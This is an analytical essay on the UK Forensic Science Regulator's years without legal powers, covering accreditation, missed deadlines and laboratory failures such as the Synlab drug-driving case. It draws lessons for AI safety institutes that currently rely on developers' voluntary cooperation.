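# What the UK Forensic Science Regulator's record implies for an AI standards authority with enforcement powers

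## Forensic science, accreditation and the Regulator: the background

The Forensic Science Regulator is the public office that sets quality standards for forensic science in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. The British government created the post in July 2007. For almost fourteen years the Regulator could publish standards, advise and persuade, but had no legal power to make a laboratory comply. Parliament granted that power in the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 (the 2021 Act), and a statutory code of practice under the Act (the Code) took effect on 2 October 2023. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, sponsors the Regulator, who works independently of it.

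An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models. The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They mainly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and mostly rely on voluntary access, which developers may refuse without legal penalty. The Regulator was in much the same position before 2021, as an expert public body that depended on the cooperation of the organisations it examined. Few if any published sources draw this comparison, so it is an inference from the shared structure. An institute tests models itself, however, whereas the Regulator does not test blood or fingerprints and relies on others to inspect the laboratories that do.

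### Who does forensic work, who buys it and how it reaches a court

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic Science on Trial* (2005) defines forensic science as science used for the purposes of the law. The field includes DNA profiling, toxicology (finding drugs in blood, for instance), the comparison of fingerprints, fibres and footwear marks, and now, in very large volume, the recovery of data from phones and computers. A forensic provider is any organisation that does such work for criminal cases, whether a company, a police force's own unit or a government laboratory.

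Companies do most of the traditional laboratory work that police forces send out. Mark Pearse, a director of the largest, Eurofins Forensic Services, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 18 November 2025 that the market for traditional forensics in England and Wales was worth £100 million to £110 million a year (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Eurofins and Cellmark, a struggling competitor that it bought in August 2024, have a combined turnover of just over £90 million. Key Forensic Services, with about 235 staff, turns over about £18 million. Brian Sims, summarising the Lords committee's 2026 report on forensic science for a security magazine, gives Eurofins more than 80% of external forensic services, which fits those figures.

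Police forces do much of their forensic work themselves. Their staff search crime scenes and compare fingerprints, and some forces run laboratories. According to Pearse, the vast majority of digital work also stays in-house, with support from small companies. The Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory belongs to the same association of providers as the big companies and the Metropolitan Police. Defence solicitors hire experts to check the prosecution's results. Some of these experts work in specialist firms, and many work alone. Pearse said that legal aid typically pays such an expert £83 an hour, while the Crown Prosecution Service pays about £130 for help in preparing a case.

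The main buyers are the 43 police forces of England and Wales. They buy in regional groups, most now through BlueLight Commercial, a non-profit company owned by the national bodies of police chiefs and police commissioners. The contracts set a price for each test, listed by product code, but don't guarantee any volume of work. Inside each force, a submissions unit usually stands between the detective and the laboratory and must keep what it sends within budget. Pearse complained that this arrangement can leave a non-scientist ordering tests from a list, when the scientist should first hear what the investigation needs to find out.

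The Commons committee described the usual path of a piece of evidence. A scenes-of-crime officer recovers an item from the scene, the victim or a suspect, and the police decide what to submit. A forensic scientist chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results, then either passes intelligence to the police or writes a witness statement. If the case goes to court, the court either hears the statement read aloud or hears from the scientist as an expert witness. The committee found that forensic science mainly contributes intelligence to investigators, and that evidence at trial is a small though very significant part of its contribution.

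Interpretation is a separate skill from testing. Pearse distinguished the source of a trace (whose DNA it is) from the activity that left it there (how the DNA came to be on a knife). Courts mostly want to know about the activity, and no machine provides that answer.

When the police commission forensic work, the court relies on the result but neither chooses nor pays the laboratory. Amoako and McCartney observed in *The UK forensic science regulator* (2021) that the police set requirements as the customer and buy analysis as a commodity, and that those requirements may not match the needs of the justice system as a whole. A hidden error does far more harm to a defendant than to the force that bought the test, which is a fair reason for somebody outside the contract to set the quality standard.

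### The Regulator's creation and the end of the state laboratory

The state-owned Forensic Science Service dominated the field for years. Police forces used it free of charge until 1991, when it became an executive agency of the Home Office and began charging them. Private competitors arrived during the 1990s. In July 2003 the Home Secretary, David Blunkett, announced a plan to turn the Service into a public-private partnership. The Commons committee opened its inquiry the following year, largely to assess how this would affect the justice system.

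*Forensic Science on Trial* came out in March 2005, when the Service still held around 85% of the external market. The committee wanted a Forensic Science Advisory Council to act as a regulator of that market and monitor how the justice system used forensic science. Amoako and McCartney trace the idea to a Royal Commission that reported in 1993, after wrongful convictions in which unreliable forensic evidence had played a part. The Council for the Registration of Forensic Practitioners came first, in 1999, as a voluntary register of individual experts. It could not support itself from registration fees, and it closed in 2009.

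In 2007 the government rejected the proposed advisory council and created the Regulator, with a narrower job. Its task, according to that July's ministerial statement, reproduced in the Home Office's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 Explanatory Notes* (2021), was to "advise Government and the Criminal Justice System on quality standards". The Regulator was to identify where the field needed new standards, lead their development and make sure somebody monitored them. The post carried no statutory power to investigate or enforce, and no remit over the market. But it went further than the old register by covering organisations and their methods and procedures, as well as the competence of the people in them.

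The forensics market changed while the Regulator's office was still new. According to the Law Gazette, the government announced on 14 December 2010 that it would wind down the Forensic Science Service, which then held about 60% of the market. The Service closed in March 2012, leaving the work to private companies and police units, and the balance shifted towards the police. *The Home Office's oversight of forensic services* (National Audit Office, 2014) cites survey figures in which police forces' spending on outside providers fell from £104 million in 2012–13 to an estimated £81 million in 2014–15, while their in-house spending rose from £113 million to an estimated £122 million.

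Companies told the auditors that this competition was unfair, partly because police laboratories could put off the cost of accreditation. The complaint had some merit, because a company had to show accreditation, or a plan for getting it, before it could sell through the Home Office's national purchasing framework, while a police unit working for its own force didn't need to sell through the framework.

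Four people have held the office, not counting one interim Regulator. Andrew Rennison, the first, was in post by 2008, when he published its first business plan. Gillian Tully, the second, issued her first annual report in 2015. Rupert Shute followed as interim Regulator, according to the police service's Forensic Capability Network (FCN, 2021). Gary Pugh, the first to hold the post under statute, served from 16 May 2021 to 25 July 2025, according to the government's biographical page, *Gary Pugh*. Marc Bailey, who came from the medicines regulator, began a three-year term on 26 July 2025 (Home Office, 2025).

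### How accreditation works

Accreditation is a formal finding by an independent body that an organisation is competent to do specified work to a specified standard. One of the Regulator's original objectives was to get every provider accredited, including police units. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which the government has appointed as the sole national accreditation body, makes these findings. It also accredits medical laboratories, calibration firms and many others. Its chief executive, Matt Gantley, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 9 December 2025 that it accredits about 2,500 organisations, of which around 92 do forensic work, up from 71 in 2020 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025).

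Accreditation starts from a published standard, which for a forensic laboratory is normally ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. The laboratory compares its own practice with the clauses of the standard, fixes what falls short, and applies. According to UKAS, the laboratory submits its main policies and procedures, names the activities it wants accredited, and pays an application fee. It can also ask for a pre-assessment, an informal visit to find large gaps early.

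The next step is the initial assessment, in which a lead assessor, usually with technical assessors who know the discipline, goes through records, interviews staff and watches them work. The team sorts its findings into mandatory ones, where the laboratory has clearly missed a requirement, and recommended improvements. The laboratory then has about three months to show that it has dealt with the mandatory findings. The assessors recommend whether to grant accreditation, but a UKAS decision-maker who took no part in the visit makes the decision. UKAS publishes a schedule of exactly which activities each accreditation covers, so a laboratory may be accredited for DNA profiling but not for another test it sells.

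Accreditation runs in four-year cycles. The first surveillance visit comes about six months after accreditation is granted, further visits follow yearly, and UKAS reassesses the whole management system in the fourth year. At surveillance visits, assessors check only a sample of the laboratory's work. Under UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021), they must cover every technical activity at least once in the four years, so a given test may go a long time without anyone from outside watching it. The same rules describe an assessment as "a sampling exercise" and require the assessors to warn the laboratory at the closing meeting that there may be faults they did not find.

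UKAS also normally sends the laboratory a plan about four weeks before a visit, including the activities it intends to watch. It can visit unannounced, for example after a complaint or a whistleblower's tip, and Gantley said it would also do so at the Regulator's request. It sends no plan for these visits, but it may still give a day's warning to make sure that it can get in and that work is under way.

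UKAS funds its accreditation work from the fees of the organisations it assesses, which its own documents call customers. It takes no government money for this work and distributes no profit. To guard against bias from its dependence on fees, it separates the accreditation decision from the assessment visit and forbids its assessors to act as consultants. It also keeps what it learns confidential unless the laboratory agrees to disclosure or the law requires it. This confidentiality mattered a good deal to a regulator without legal powers, because the body that knew most about a laboratory's weaknesses could not freely pass that information on.

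### Validation

Assessors spend much of their time checking whether a laboratory has validated its methods. Validation is documented testing that shows a method works for its intended use and identifies its limits.

Police forces and companies both estimate vehicle speeds from CCTV footage by dividing the distance a vehicle travels between two frames by the time between them. If a car covers 10 metres and the recorder puts the frames 0.8 seconds apart, the estimated speed is 12.5 metres per second, or 28 miles per hour. If the true interval was 0.7 seconds, the car was doing 32. Where the limit is 30, that error of a tenth of a second would make a speeding driver appear to be within the limit.

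To validate the method, a provider would drive a car past cameras many times at independently measured speeds, varying the recorder, distance, angle and light, and compare each estimate with the known speed. The provider would then document how large the errors were and the conditions in which nobody should use the method. An analyst who has skipped this can still produce a figure that looks just as precise to a jury.

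### Standards, accreditation, compliance and regulation

ISO/IEC 17025 is a standard, a document that applies to testing laboratories of every kind. Accreditation is a finding by UKAS that a laboratory can competently do a particular test, such as measuring drugs in drivers' blood, to that standard.

Compliance with the Code is separate from accreditation, because the Regulator sets requirements for each activity that are specific to criminal justice. Gantley told the Lords committee that only 67% of the accredited forensic organisations complied with the Code. Accreditation is also not always required for compliance. For routine collection of CCTV footage, for example, the Code requires front-line officers to meet a police framework of standards and training, and UKAS is not involved.

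Regulation is done by a public authority, which writes the Code, finds out who follows it, investigates and, since the 2021 Act, can order a provider to put things right or stop. UKAS can suspend or withdraw the accreditation it grants, but it cannot forbid anyone to practise, and Gantley told the committee that "we are not a regulator". Accreditation and compliance with the Code do not guarantee correct results. Pugh told the same hearing that probably the largest quality failure he dealt with in office was at a company that had full accreditation and appeared to comply with the Code.

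## How the Regulator worked without legal powers, 2008 to 2021

In January 2019 Gillian Tully told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that, without legal powers, she had three ways to bring providers up to her standards. She could persuade them, police forces could demand compliance in their contracts, and courts could look harder at evidence from experts who had not complied. She also set target dates, named those who fell behind in her annual reports, and investigated failures when the people concerned let her. Five Home Office civil servants supported her, along with expert advisory groups and a little help from the department's science secretariat.

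### The codes and the work of persuasion

Before the Regulator existed, UKAS accredited forensic laboratories without specifying how accurate measurements had to be, so each laboratory defined its own standards. The non-statutory codes replaced these with one set of requirements, which Amoako and McCartney count as a real achievement. The codes built on ISO/IEC 17025 and added rules for criminal work, such as that the people who develop a method should not also approve it for live cases. They left the choice of technique to the laboratory, so two laboratories could be accredited for the same test and still do it differently.

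Uptake of the codes was slow at first. According to Tully's last *Annual Report* (2021), two organisations had shown adherence to the codes as part of their accreditation in 2014, and 48 had done so by 2020. Most of that growth came after October 2017, when she began to require a UKAS assessment against the codes as well as the international standard. The number of organisations with some ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for forensic work rose from 50 to 70 over the same period.

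Nobody knows what share of the field these figures represent. In her *Annual Report*, Tully (2019) conceded that she could not tell how many organisations sold forensic services without accreditation. Providers did not have to register with anyone. She could ask police chiefs to map the work inside their forces, but she had no way to map the work of very small companies.

Tully spent much of her time on persuasion, and gave at least 17 talks in the year to November 2018. Persuasion worked best on people who already wanted to improve. Police collision investigators, who reconstruct road crashes, had never validated their methods, and they organised a national effort to validate them. Where they found weaknesses, small firms helped them design better equipment. West Midlands Police standardised its workflows and training to get its computer forensics accredited. Prosecutors then asked for less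 extra work and the defence raised fewer challenges.

Other groups did not meet the Regulator's standards. When Tully's term ended, no image comparison expert (someone who tells a court whether, say, a face on CCTV matches a suspect's) held the required accreditation. She had offered police chiefs an alternative to accreditation for simple firearms classification if they drew up an adequate quality control system themselves, but they never did. Even the Home Office, which had asked her to set standards for forensic databases, did not meet her standard for the National DNA Database. Its officials hinted in 2019 that they did not plan to, and the database still fell short in January 2021.

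Tully used her annual reports to put pressure on police forces by naming them. In March 2019 she listed five that had not done the checks needed to move their officers' DNA profiles to a new database, which reveals when an officer has contaminated a crime scene sample. By January 2021 all but two of the territorial forces had finished the transfer, and checks against the new database had led to the removal of 1,440 contaminant profiles from the National DNA Database. Tully had only letters and publicity to work with, so this counts in favour of persuasion. But she was asking for an administrative check, which costs far less than accreditation.

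### Three target dates

The Regulator set an accreditation date for each forensic discipline. These included digital forensics, fingerprint comparison and crime scene examination, which together made up a large part of the forensic work that police forces did themselves.

In December 2011 Andrew Rennison announced that all digital forensic work would need accreditation by 2015. The deadline for most of it later moved to October 2017. UKAS's *Further supplementary written evidence* to Parliament attributes the change to feedback from practitioners that they could not be ready. Tully told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in early 2018 that 17 of 46 police providers (37%) had some digital accreditation when the new deadline passed. That figure may be too high. Police Professional's *Forensic regulator calls for statutory powers as ongoing cuts ‘threaten’ criminal justice*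 reports that UKAS had made 17 grants of accreditation to only 12 legal entities, and that the grants covered only part of those entities' digital work. Counting entities instead of grants would lower the share to about 26%. This was still an increase, since only one force had held any digital accreditation a year and a half earlier.

The forces that missed the deadline faced no penalty. Tully asked them to disclose this to the courts, and they went on examining phones. Progress slowed markedly over the following year because forces had turned their attention to fingerprints.

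In 2014 the third issue of the codes set a deadline of October 2018 for fingerprint bureaux. The Court of Appeal had already criticised fingerprint examiners in 2011, in *R v Smith*, for not keeping notes as they worked, and had asked the Regulator to ensure that common standards existed. Tully paid for workshops in 2015 and 2017 to help bureaux prepare, yet in 2017 some still did not accept that they needed to take notes. Around the start of 2018 every bureau told the deputy chief constable leading the effort that its status was "green". Tully was sceptical and expected 13 police providers to succeed. Only three bureaux in England and Wales met the deadline: a regional unit in the East Midlands, Dyfed-Powys Police and the National Crime Agency. There were fewer bureaux than the 43 forces, because some forces share one, but three was still a very small proportion.

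Five months later the position had changed because of a law that had nothing to do with the Regulator. In 2009 the European Union had adopted a decision requiring member states to use accredited laboratories for DNA and fingerprints. Britain opted out in 2013 and rejoined in 2016, which put it in breach at once, and the bureaux carried on much as before. Around May 2018 police leaders realised that the government was going to write the requirement into domestic law, and the pace of work increased enormously. By January 2019 Tully expected about 80% of bureaux to hold accreditation when the law took effect, which it did on 25 March. Three forces had not applied, and she wrote to their chief officers asking for an assurance that they would send their fingerprint work to accredited forces.

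Tully concluded that some organisations will comply only when the law requires it, and that it would be hard to make a clearer case for giving her powers. The timing supports her, but by May 2018 the bureaux already had years of guidance, and a national police programme helped them. The law made fingerprints the priority, and the earlier preparation probably explains why so many bureaux could then move so fast. Their progress came partly at the expense of digital forensics, since the forces had no new money for either. Britain was in breach of the European decision from 2016, but this seems to have prompted no action until the duty was about to fall on the bureaux themselves, on a fixed date.

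The deadline for accrediting crime scene examination, also set in 2014, was October 2020. In early 2019 Tully already thought it unlikely that every force would have all its scene work accredited by then. The pandemic disrupted UKAS's assessments, and the Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulatory Notice 03/2020* (2020) moved the deadline to 1 October 2021. In her final report Tully welcomed the first police collaboration to gain accreditation, a joint unit for Bedfordshire, Cambridgeshire and Hertfordshire. Its accreditation covered only volume crime, such as burglary. The pandemic was a fair reason for a delay, but most forces would probably have missed the original deadline anyway.

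In February 2018 Tully told MPs that she could reach "80% to 90% compliance" without legal powers. Police forces' compliance was far below that on all three dates.

### Contracts and the incentive to undercut

The large commercial laboratories, on the other hand, had complied for years without any statute requiring it. They had good reason to, since in most of the core laboratory disciplines every contract between the police and an outside provider required compliance.

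Contracts did not cover the police's own laboratories, and they worked with outside companies only if police buyers insisted on the standards, which buyers of digital forensics often did not. Tully's *Annual Report* (2018) described police awarding contracts to cheap digital companies without adequately checking whether they would be accredited in time. Many were not, and the companies that had paid for accreditation lost out. A year later, Tully told the Lords committee that the police had just extended their largest contract with a digital provider, although that provider did not meet the standards and others did.

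The large laboratories put the overhead of accreditation at about 15% to 20%, and the burden is heavier for small firms. If examining a phone costs £500 before that overhead, an accredited firm has to charge £575 to £600 to break even, while an unaccredited rival can charge £500. A buyer who looks mostly at price will choose the rival, which the Regulator could not penalise before 2021. Tully saw a significant risk to quality in any tender where cost made up more than half the score.

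The problem was worse in defence work, because solicitors paid through legal aid generally had to accept the lowest quote, whatever the quality of the work. An expert who paid for accreditation and passed on the cost could therefore expect to lose the job. Legal aid fees for forensic work had also fallen, before adjusting for inflation, to between 38% and 73% of their level before October 2011, depending on the discipline.

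In January 2018 Tully warned that providers who ignored the standards would gradually get less work. Some small companies had already decided not to move towards compliance until somebody could enforce it, and told her so. Their decision seems reasonable given the prices they faced. The same logic should hold for any voluntary standard that costs money to meet and whose benefits the buyer can't easily see. Safety testing of AI models may well be such a case, though this is an inference from the economics and doesn't appear in the forensic sources.

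Police laboratories had to compete for money with everything else a force does, although they had no rivals to undercut them. The National Police Chiefs' Council (2018) responded to Tully's criticism by saying that chief constables faced difficult decisions about limited resources and remained completely committed to accreditation. Tully had some sympathy, and told the Lords committee that chief officers do not make quality standards a top priority without legislation behind them.

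### The courts as a check

A court could still insist on the standards if neither the provider nor the buyer did. The Criminal Procedure Rules, which have governed criminal cases in England and Wales since 2005, gradually placed stricter demands on experts. From 2014 an expert's report had to include information about the reliability of the evidence. From 2017 experts had to make several declarations, including one about the code of conduct they worked to. From 2019 they had to tell the side instructing them about anything that might undermine their credibility. Tully went further in her guidance, advising experts who did not comply with her codes to say so in their statements and explain in an annex what they had done to reduce the risk.

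In principle this could penalise non-compliance when it mattered most, but the courts seem to have made little use of it. Michael Stockdale, a law professor, searched two legal databases on Tully's behalf and found very few judgments on appeal or review that referred to the rules on experts. This may be because lawyers understood the rules and applied them well, but the Forensic Science Regulator's *Newsletter No. 30* (2018) suggests otherwise. Courts were still calling scientists to give evidence on the basis of interim or abbreviated reports that broke the rules, without objection from the prosecution, the defence or the judges. Some judges did not know about the accreditation requirements, according to a government review that the Labour MP Darren Jones quoted in the debate printed in Hansard's *Forensic Science Regulator and Biometrics Strategy Bill* (2020).

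Tully (2020), in *Annual Report*, wrote that courts should not have to judge which of two experts is "better". But because she had no legal powers, she was asking them to do nearly that. Courts also rely heavily on the other side to point out weaknesses in an expert's evidence, and for most defendants this means finding an expert who will work at legal aid rates.

### Investigations by consent

When someone reported a quality failure, Tully could ask questions but could not compel answers, though asking was often enough. After several people raised concerns about one practitioner, she held a series of meetings with that person, who changed procedures and sent her sample statements to check. After the 2017 discovery of manipulated data at Randox Testing Services, a toxicology company, she asked the other major toxicology providers to audit a random selection of their cases. All of them did,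 and none reported any manipulation. The companies audited themselves, on small samples, and Tully acknowledged that the audits would probably have missed a problem confined to a few cases.

The Regulator had no legal power to make a company stop work. She once wrote to a company asking it to stop reporting cases for a while. She told the Lords committee that the most she could add in such a letter was an instruction to show it to any future client, and then she could only hope that the client took notice.

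Reports of quality failures to Tully's office rose from 34 in 2014–15 to 84 in 2017–18. Tully took this as a sign that laboratories with proper systems were finding and reporting more of their mistakes. Amoako and McCartney point out that a rise could equally mean more mistakes. The breakdown slightly supports Tully's reading, since she classed 14 of the reports as high risk in 2016–17 and only 6 the year after, but the numbers are too small to settle it. Some failures surely went unreported. Employees who went to the Regulator might have had no legal protection from dismissal, because she was not on the official list of people whistleblowers can safely approach. The minister told MPs in 2018 that the Regulator could join the list once her office had a legal basis.

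### Did the science improve, and what did providers want?

Compliance is only worth having if it makes results more reliable. In their 2021 paper, Amoako and McCartney tried to judge whether it had. They listed five things that the justice system requires of forensic providers, such as accuracy, value for money and public confidence, and the five objectives that the Home Secretary had set for the Regulator. They then used public documents and 18 interviews with forensic scientists and others in the field to assess whether the office could deliver each one. They concluded that the role could not be considered fit for purpose while evidence of its effect was lacking. They argued that the available figures were counts of standards written and laboratories accredited, and that nobody had measured whether the quality of the work had changed.

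This is a fair criticism, but a lack of evidence that assessment works does not show that it fails, and there was some evidence that it found real faults. In the year to October 2017 UKAS made 23 visits to check providers against the codes and recorded more than 700 shortcomings, about 30 a visit. Many concerned the validation of methods. Fingerprint bureaux that gained accreditation had tested themselves on marks whose source they already knew, so they had some idea of how well they did on difficult ones. None of this shows that fewer wrong results reached the courts. *Written evidence from Dr Emmanuel Nsiah Amoako* later recommended the approach of the Care Quality Commission, the health and social care regulator, which tries to measure its effect on the services it inspects.

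The second study, *Swapping Carrots for Sticks* (Amoako and McCartney, 2022), examined what practitioners expected legal powers to do. Between October 2018 and March 2019, Amoako and McCartney interviewed 18 people by telephone for 25 to 60 minutes each: four from police forensic units, seven from private providers (two large and five small) and seven independent practitioners, among them academics, consultants and a solicitor. Three of the small providers had no accreditation. Both papers come from Amoako's doctoral research and report 18 interviews, so they probably draw on the same ones and should not count as two independent samples.

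Most of those interviewed thought that the voluntary system had left gaps, above all in police forces, and that legal powers would bring some urgency. A police forensic director said senior officers saw accreditation as bureaucratic and that, unless it was in legislation, "people may choose to follow or not". But many of those who welcomed the powers also feared that an order to stop work would put small firms out of business when they were competent but could not afford accreditation. They thought defendants would suffer most, because small firms do most of the defence work. Even under the voluntary system, one sole trader had already given up the services for which the Regulator required accreditation.

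Some worried about forces' motives for seeking accreditation. A director from a regional police consortium said forces were getting their fingerprint bureaux accredited to satisfy the new law and forgetting why they should want quality. Others thought a Regulator who could ban a provider would effectively decide what evidence a court could hear, which is a judge's job. Most doubted that such a small office could carry out meaningful inspections, and several said the underlying problem was funding, which the planned powers did not address. One former company director would rather the Regulator had no powers than ineffective ones.

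These forecasts come from a small group of volunteers, and most of the providers among them were already accredited. The interviews also took place in the months between the missed fingerprint deadline and the new fingerprint law, which helps explain why people had the force of legislation in mind. One small company refused to take part because, it said, it had to manage its relationship with the Regulator carefully, so the Regulator could evidently make a small firm nervous even without legal powers.

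### Ten years of waiting for a law

The Commons committee first called for legal powers in 2011, when the government was closing the Forensic Science Service, and asked for proposals "immediately". It repeated the call in July 2013 and asked for a decision by March 2014. In November 2013, ministers replied in *The Government Response to the Second Report from the House of Commons* (Home Office, 2013) that regulation without a statute "has been effective" so far. They admitted that it might stop being effective, and that providers working for the defence had been harder to bring under regulation. On the same day, the minister responsible launched a consultation on making the standards mandatory for everyone (Baker, 2013).

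The claim of success had some basis at the time. The commercial laboratories were compliant, and most police forces expected to complete accreditation for their DNA work that year. But police laboratories had yet to face their first big test, in digital forensics. The government also defended leaving the European rules on DNA and fingerprint laboratories by saying that a Regulator with legal powers would make those rules irrelevant. It then left without creating the powers, so for some years fingerprint bureaux were subject to neither the European rules nor a Regulator with legal powers.

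In January 2015 a senior judge, Sir Brian Leveson, also supported legal powers for the Regulator in a review of the criminal courts. The government published an analysis of the consultation responses in July 2015 but did not give its own view. In March 2016 it promised in its forensic strategy to introduce the powers before the end of that Parliament, and the Commons committee called for them again in September. The Parliament ended early, in 2017, and the Regulator still had no legal powers.

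In March 2018 Chris Green, a Conservative backbencher, introduced a private member's bill, meaning one brought by an individual MP rather than the government. Home Office officials had helped to write it, and the committee urged ministers to give it time in their own programme. They did not, and the bill stalled. The Home Office's *Implementation Plan*, published in April 2019, still supported the bill but conceded that its success "cannot be guaranteed". In the meantime the minister wrote to chief constables about accreditation and promised to do so periodically.

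The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee published *Forensic science and the criminal justice system* about a week later. The committee found the quality and delivery of forensic science in England and Wales "inadequate". It blamed a lack of leadership from the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice, and noted that some police authorities sent work to unregulated providers. It wanted the Regulator to have legal powers urgently, but didn't think powers would be enough. It also wanted the Regulator to oversee the forensic market and help set fair prices for defence work, and it proposed a national board to take overall responsibility. Its verdict on quality was harsher than that of Tully, who had told MPs the year before that a large majority of the work was good. The committee had no measure of error rates, so "inadequate" is best read as a judgement on the whole system, including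 its funding and management.

By then the official reason for the delay was a shortage of parliamentary time. Tully partly accepted this in January 2019. She told the Lords committee that she did not believe ministers were deliberately delaying, but that the problem would not have arisen if they had acted when they first promised to. A year later, however, she wrote that the delay could "only now be interpreted as a lack of priority". Rogerson reported this in the Law Gazette, which asked the Home Office whether it would support a new private member's bill from Darren Jones. The department said only that it would legislate "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

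It did support the bill, which the Commons debated on 25 September 2020. Richard Fuller, a Conservative MP, was sceptical. He said regulators often ask for more powers when the problem is that they use their existing ones badly, and he asked in which cases the lack of powers had done harm. Jones named no case, but answered that the Regulator and others had tried for years to bring providers up to standard through encouragement and coordination, and had failed. His answer holds for police laboratories, which missed their deadlines. Fuller's question about harm deserved a better answer, but the data needed to give one did not exist.

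The bill became law on 29 April 2021, seven months after that debate and about ten years after the committee's first request. A lack of parliamentary time is a weak explanation for the delay. The bill was short, Home Office officials had helped to draft a similar one by early 2018, and the government found time that year for the regulations on fingerprints and DNA. Jones got the chance to introduce the bill through a ballot among MPs, which he called a "parliamentary raffle", and the Regulator might have waited longer for legal powers if someone else had won.

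## What went wrong in accredited and unaccredited laboratories

In a September 2020 debate, Richard Fuller asked which cases had suffered because the Regulator lacked legal powers. Synlab, an accredited laboratory, was then still producing drug-driving results that the police would later withdraw. Its failure was unintentional and came to light two months after the debate. Other failures happened in unaccredited work, and in at least one accredited laboratory staff allegedly altered data on purpose. Legal powers and better inspection would help with each kind of failure to a different degree.

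### Images missing from digital reports

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Lack of competence and/or integrity* (2019) described two unconnected digital units that examined devices for indecent images of children. At one, an examiner found such images but left them out of the short report that goes to prosecutors, who then lacked the information to charge the suspect with the right offence. At the other, an examiner found many thousands of images but reported only a handful.

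The Regulator did not publish the units' names or accreditation status, so the units are an imperfect example of unaccredited work, though most police digital units lacked accreditation in those years.

After the omissions were discovered, checks on each examiner's other cases found further problems. Each organisation then paid for independent re-examination of every case the examiner had handled there, and neither examiner was doing casework in the meantime. The re-examinations were still under way when the Regulator's note was published. The note doesn't give the number of cases, mention any visit by an outside assessor, or identify who first noticed the omissions.

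Its title leaves open whether the examiners were incompetent or dishonest. Most of its questions for other units were about checking, such as whether a colleague repeated the examination blind or only proofread the report, and whether the same two people always checked each other. An assessor who compared one of these reports with the list of images it was based on would have seen the gap at once, so an accreditation assessment had a good chance of catching this fault if the assessor picked an affected file.

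The errors also favoured the suspects, so defence experts had no reason to complain that a report left out most of the evidence. One of the usual outside checks on forensic work was therefore missing.

Tully told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in January 2019 that some of the referrals that worried her most came from CCTV analysis (which includes the speed estimates that a later Regulator investigated), facial comparison and parts of collision investigation. These fields had little or no accreditation, which suggests that unaccredited work carried more risk. The evidence is weak, though, because referrals depend on somebody noticing a fault and reporting it.

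### Drug-driving tests at Synlab

Since March 2015 it has been an offence in England and Wales to drive with more than a set amount of certain drugs in the blood. For a prosecution, the laboratory must show that the amount was over the limit even after allowing for measurement error. For example, if the limit is 2 units and the laboratory measures 2.5 with a margin of error of 0.3 either way, the driver was over the limit. If the margin is actually 0.8, the driver may have been under it, even though the reported measurement is still 2.5.

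Synlab Laboratory Services mainly did medical testing and had bought a company that tested employees for drugs and alcohol, but it had never done drug-driving work for the courts. Police forces badly needed capacity because one provider had lost its accreditation in 2017 and another had gone into administration in 2018. In February 2019 a group of forces led by Avon and Somerset identified Synlab as a possible supplier and asked Key Forensic Services to take it on as a subcontractor. UKAS had accredited Synlab to test for a range of drugs two months earlier, and Synlab began live casework in April.

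According to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Lessons learnt review* (2024), UKAS assessors found in June 2019 that Synlab was not fully following its procedures for duplicate tests and quality-control samples. Quality-control samples contain a known amount of drug and show whether a batch of results can be trusted. Synlab voluntarily suspended its accreditation. In August a consultant working for Key judged Synlab's methods theoretically fit for purpose, though the laboratory was not doing casework at the time. UKAS reassessed the laboratory and reinstated its accreditation the same month, with a narrower scope. The next surveillance assessment, in July 2020, was remote because of the pandemic and did not cover drug-driving work.

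Key also had doubts, so it sent Synlab blind samples spiked with a drug. The results showed differences in how Synlab applied the ion ratio, a check that the instrument has identified the right substance. Synlab investigated and assured Key that the problem was limited to one member of staff.

In November 2020 a defence expert found faults in a batch that Synlab had analysed, and referred them to the Regulator. Key stopped sending samples on 10 December. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Review of drug driving samples analysed by Synlab Laboratory Services Limited* (2021) credited the company with identifying the problem, and Pugh told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in December 2025 that the company had referred the case to the Regulator. But according to his own more detailed review from the year before, the defence expert came first, and Synlab reported itself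 only after discussions with Key. The order matters because a company that finds and reports its own mistake has a working quality system, whereas here the discovery depended on one defendant having an expert who examined the data closely.

Synlab had analysed 4,255 samples by then. It reported 2,181 of them as free of drugs or below the limit, and another 296 belonged to cases that the police dropped or that ended without a conviction. It reported the remaining 1,778 as over the limit, and the police withdrew all of those results. City AM's *Faulty lab tests* had given an interim count of 831 unreliable results, 588 of them from concluded cases. The total grew because reviewers went through the data case by case and lost all confidence in the method as a whole.

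Key retested 97 samples and could prove that 15 were over the limit. The other 82 drivers may also have been over it, because drugs break down in stored blood. Some samples no longer existed, since laboratories routinely destroy them after testing.

Pugh told the Lords committee that 1,700 prosecutions "were rescinded", but *Why more than 1,700 drug-driving prosecutions could be overturned* (Davis, 2023) reported that the police rescinded test results, not prosecutions, and that prosecutors then had to contact the people affected. The Regulator's review does not count the convictions that courts overturned. Nobody can say how many of the 1,778 drivers were under the limit, and the independent adviser who examined Synlab's science thought some batches were probably sound.

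All this testing took place under the non-statutory codes, because Synlab stopped almost three years before the statutory Code took effect. Pugh must therefore have meant the older codes when he said that the company appeared "compliant with the code". Their appendix on drug-driving analysis was still a draft, which UKAS used in its assessments, and the Regulator did not formally publish it until December 2021. The case shows that a laboratory could hold accreditation for most of 20 months while producing results that the courts could not rely on. It doesn't show that the statutory regime failed, but the statutory Code still relies heavily on accreditation.

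Further visits were slow to settle the matter. UKAS issued several assessment reports between January and August 2021, after it was clear that something was wrong, and recommended reinstating Synlab once it had dealt with the mandatory findings. The independent adviser, whom the Regulator appointed that December, reported major weaknesses in the test method three months later. UKAS withdrew the accreditation in January 2023 and backdated this to cover the whole period of drug-driving work. None of the reviewers raised concerns that Synlab had manipulated data.

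The review concluded that the powers in the 2021 Act "could have reduced or eliminated the risk". This is plausible only if the Regulator had known enough to use them. The laboratories had signed waivers that let UKAS tell the Regulator about quality problems, and UKAS did mention the suspension, but it did not suggest that the Regulator needed to act. Pugh proposed a formal arrangement under which the Regulator would hear of every suspension and assess the risk. Such an arrangement seems at least as important as the power to stop a laboratory working.

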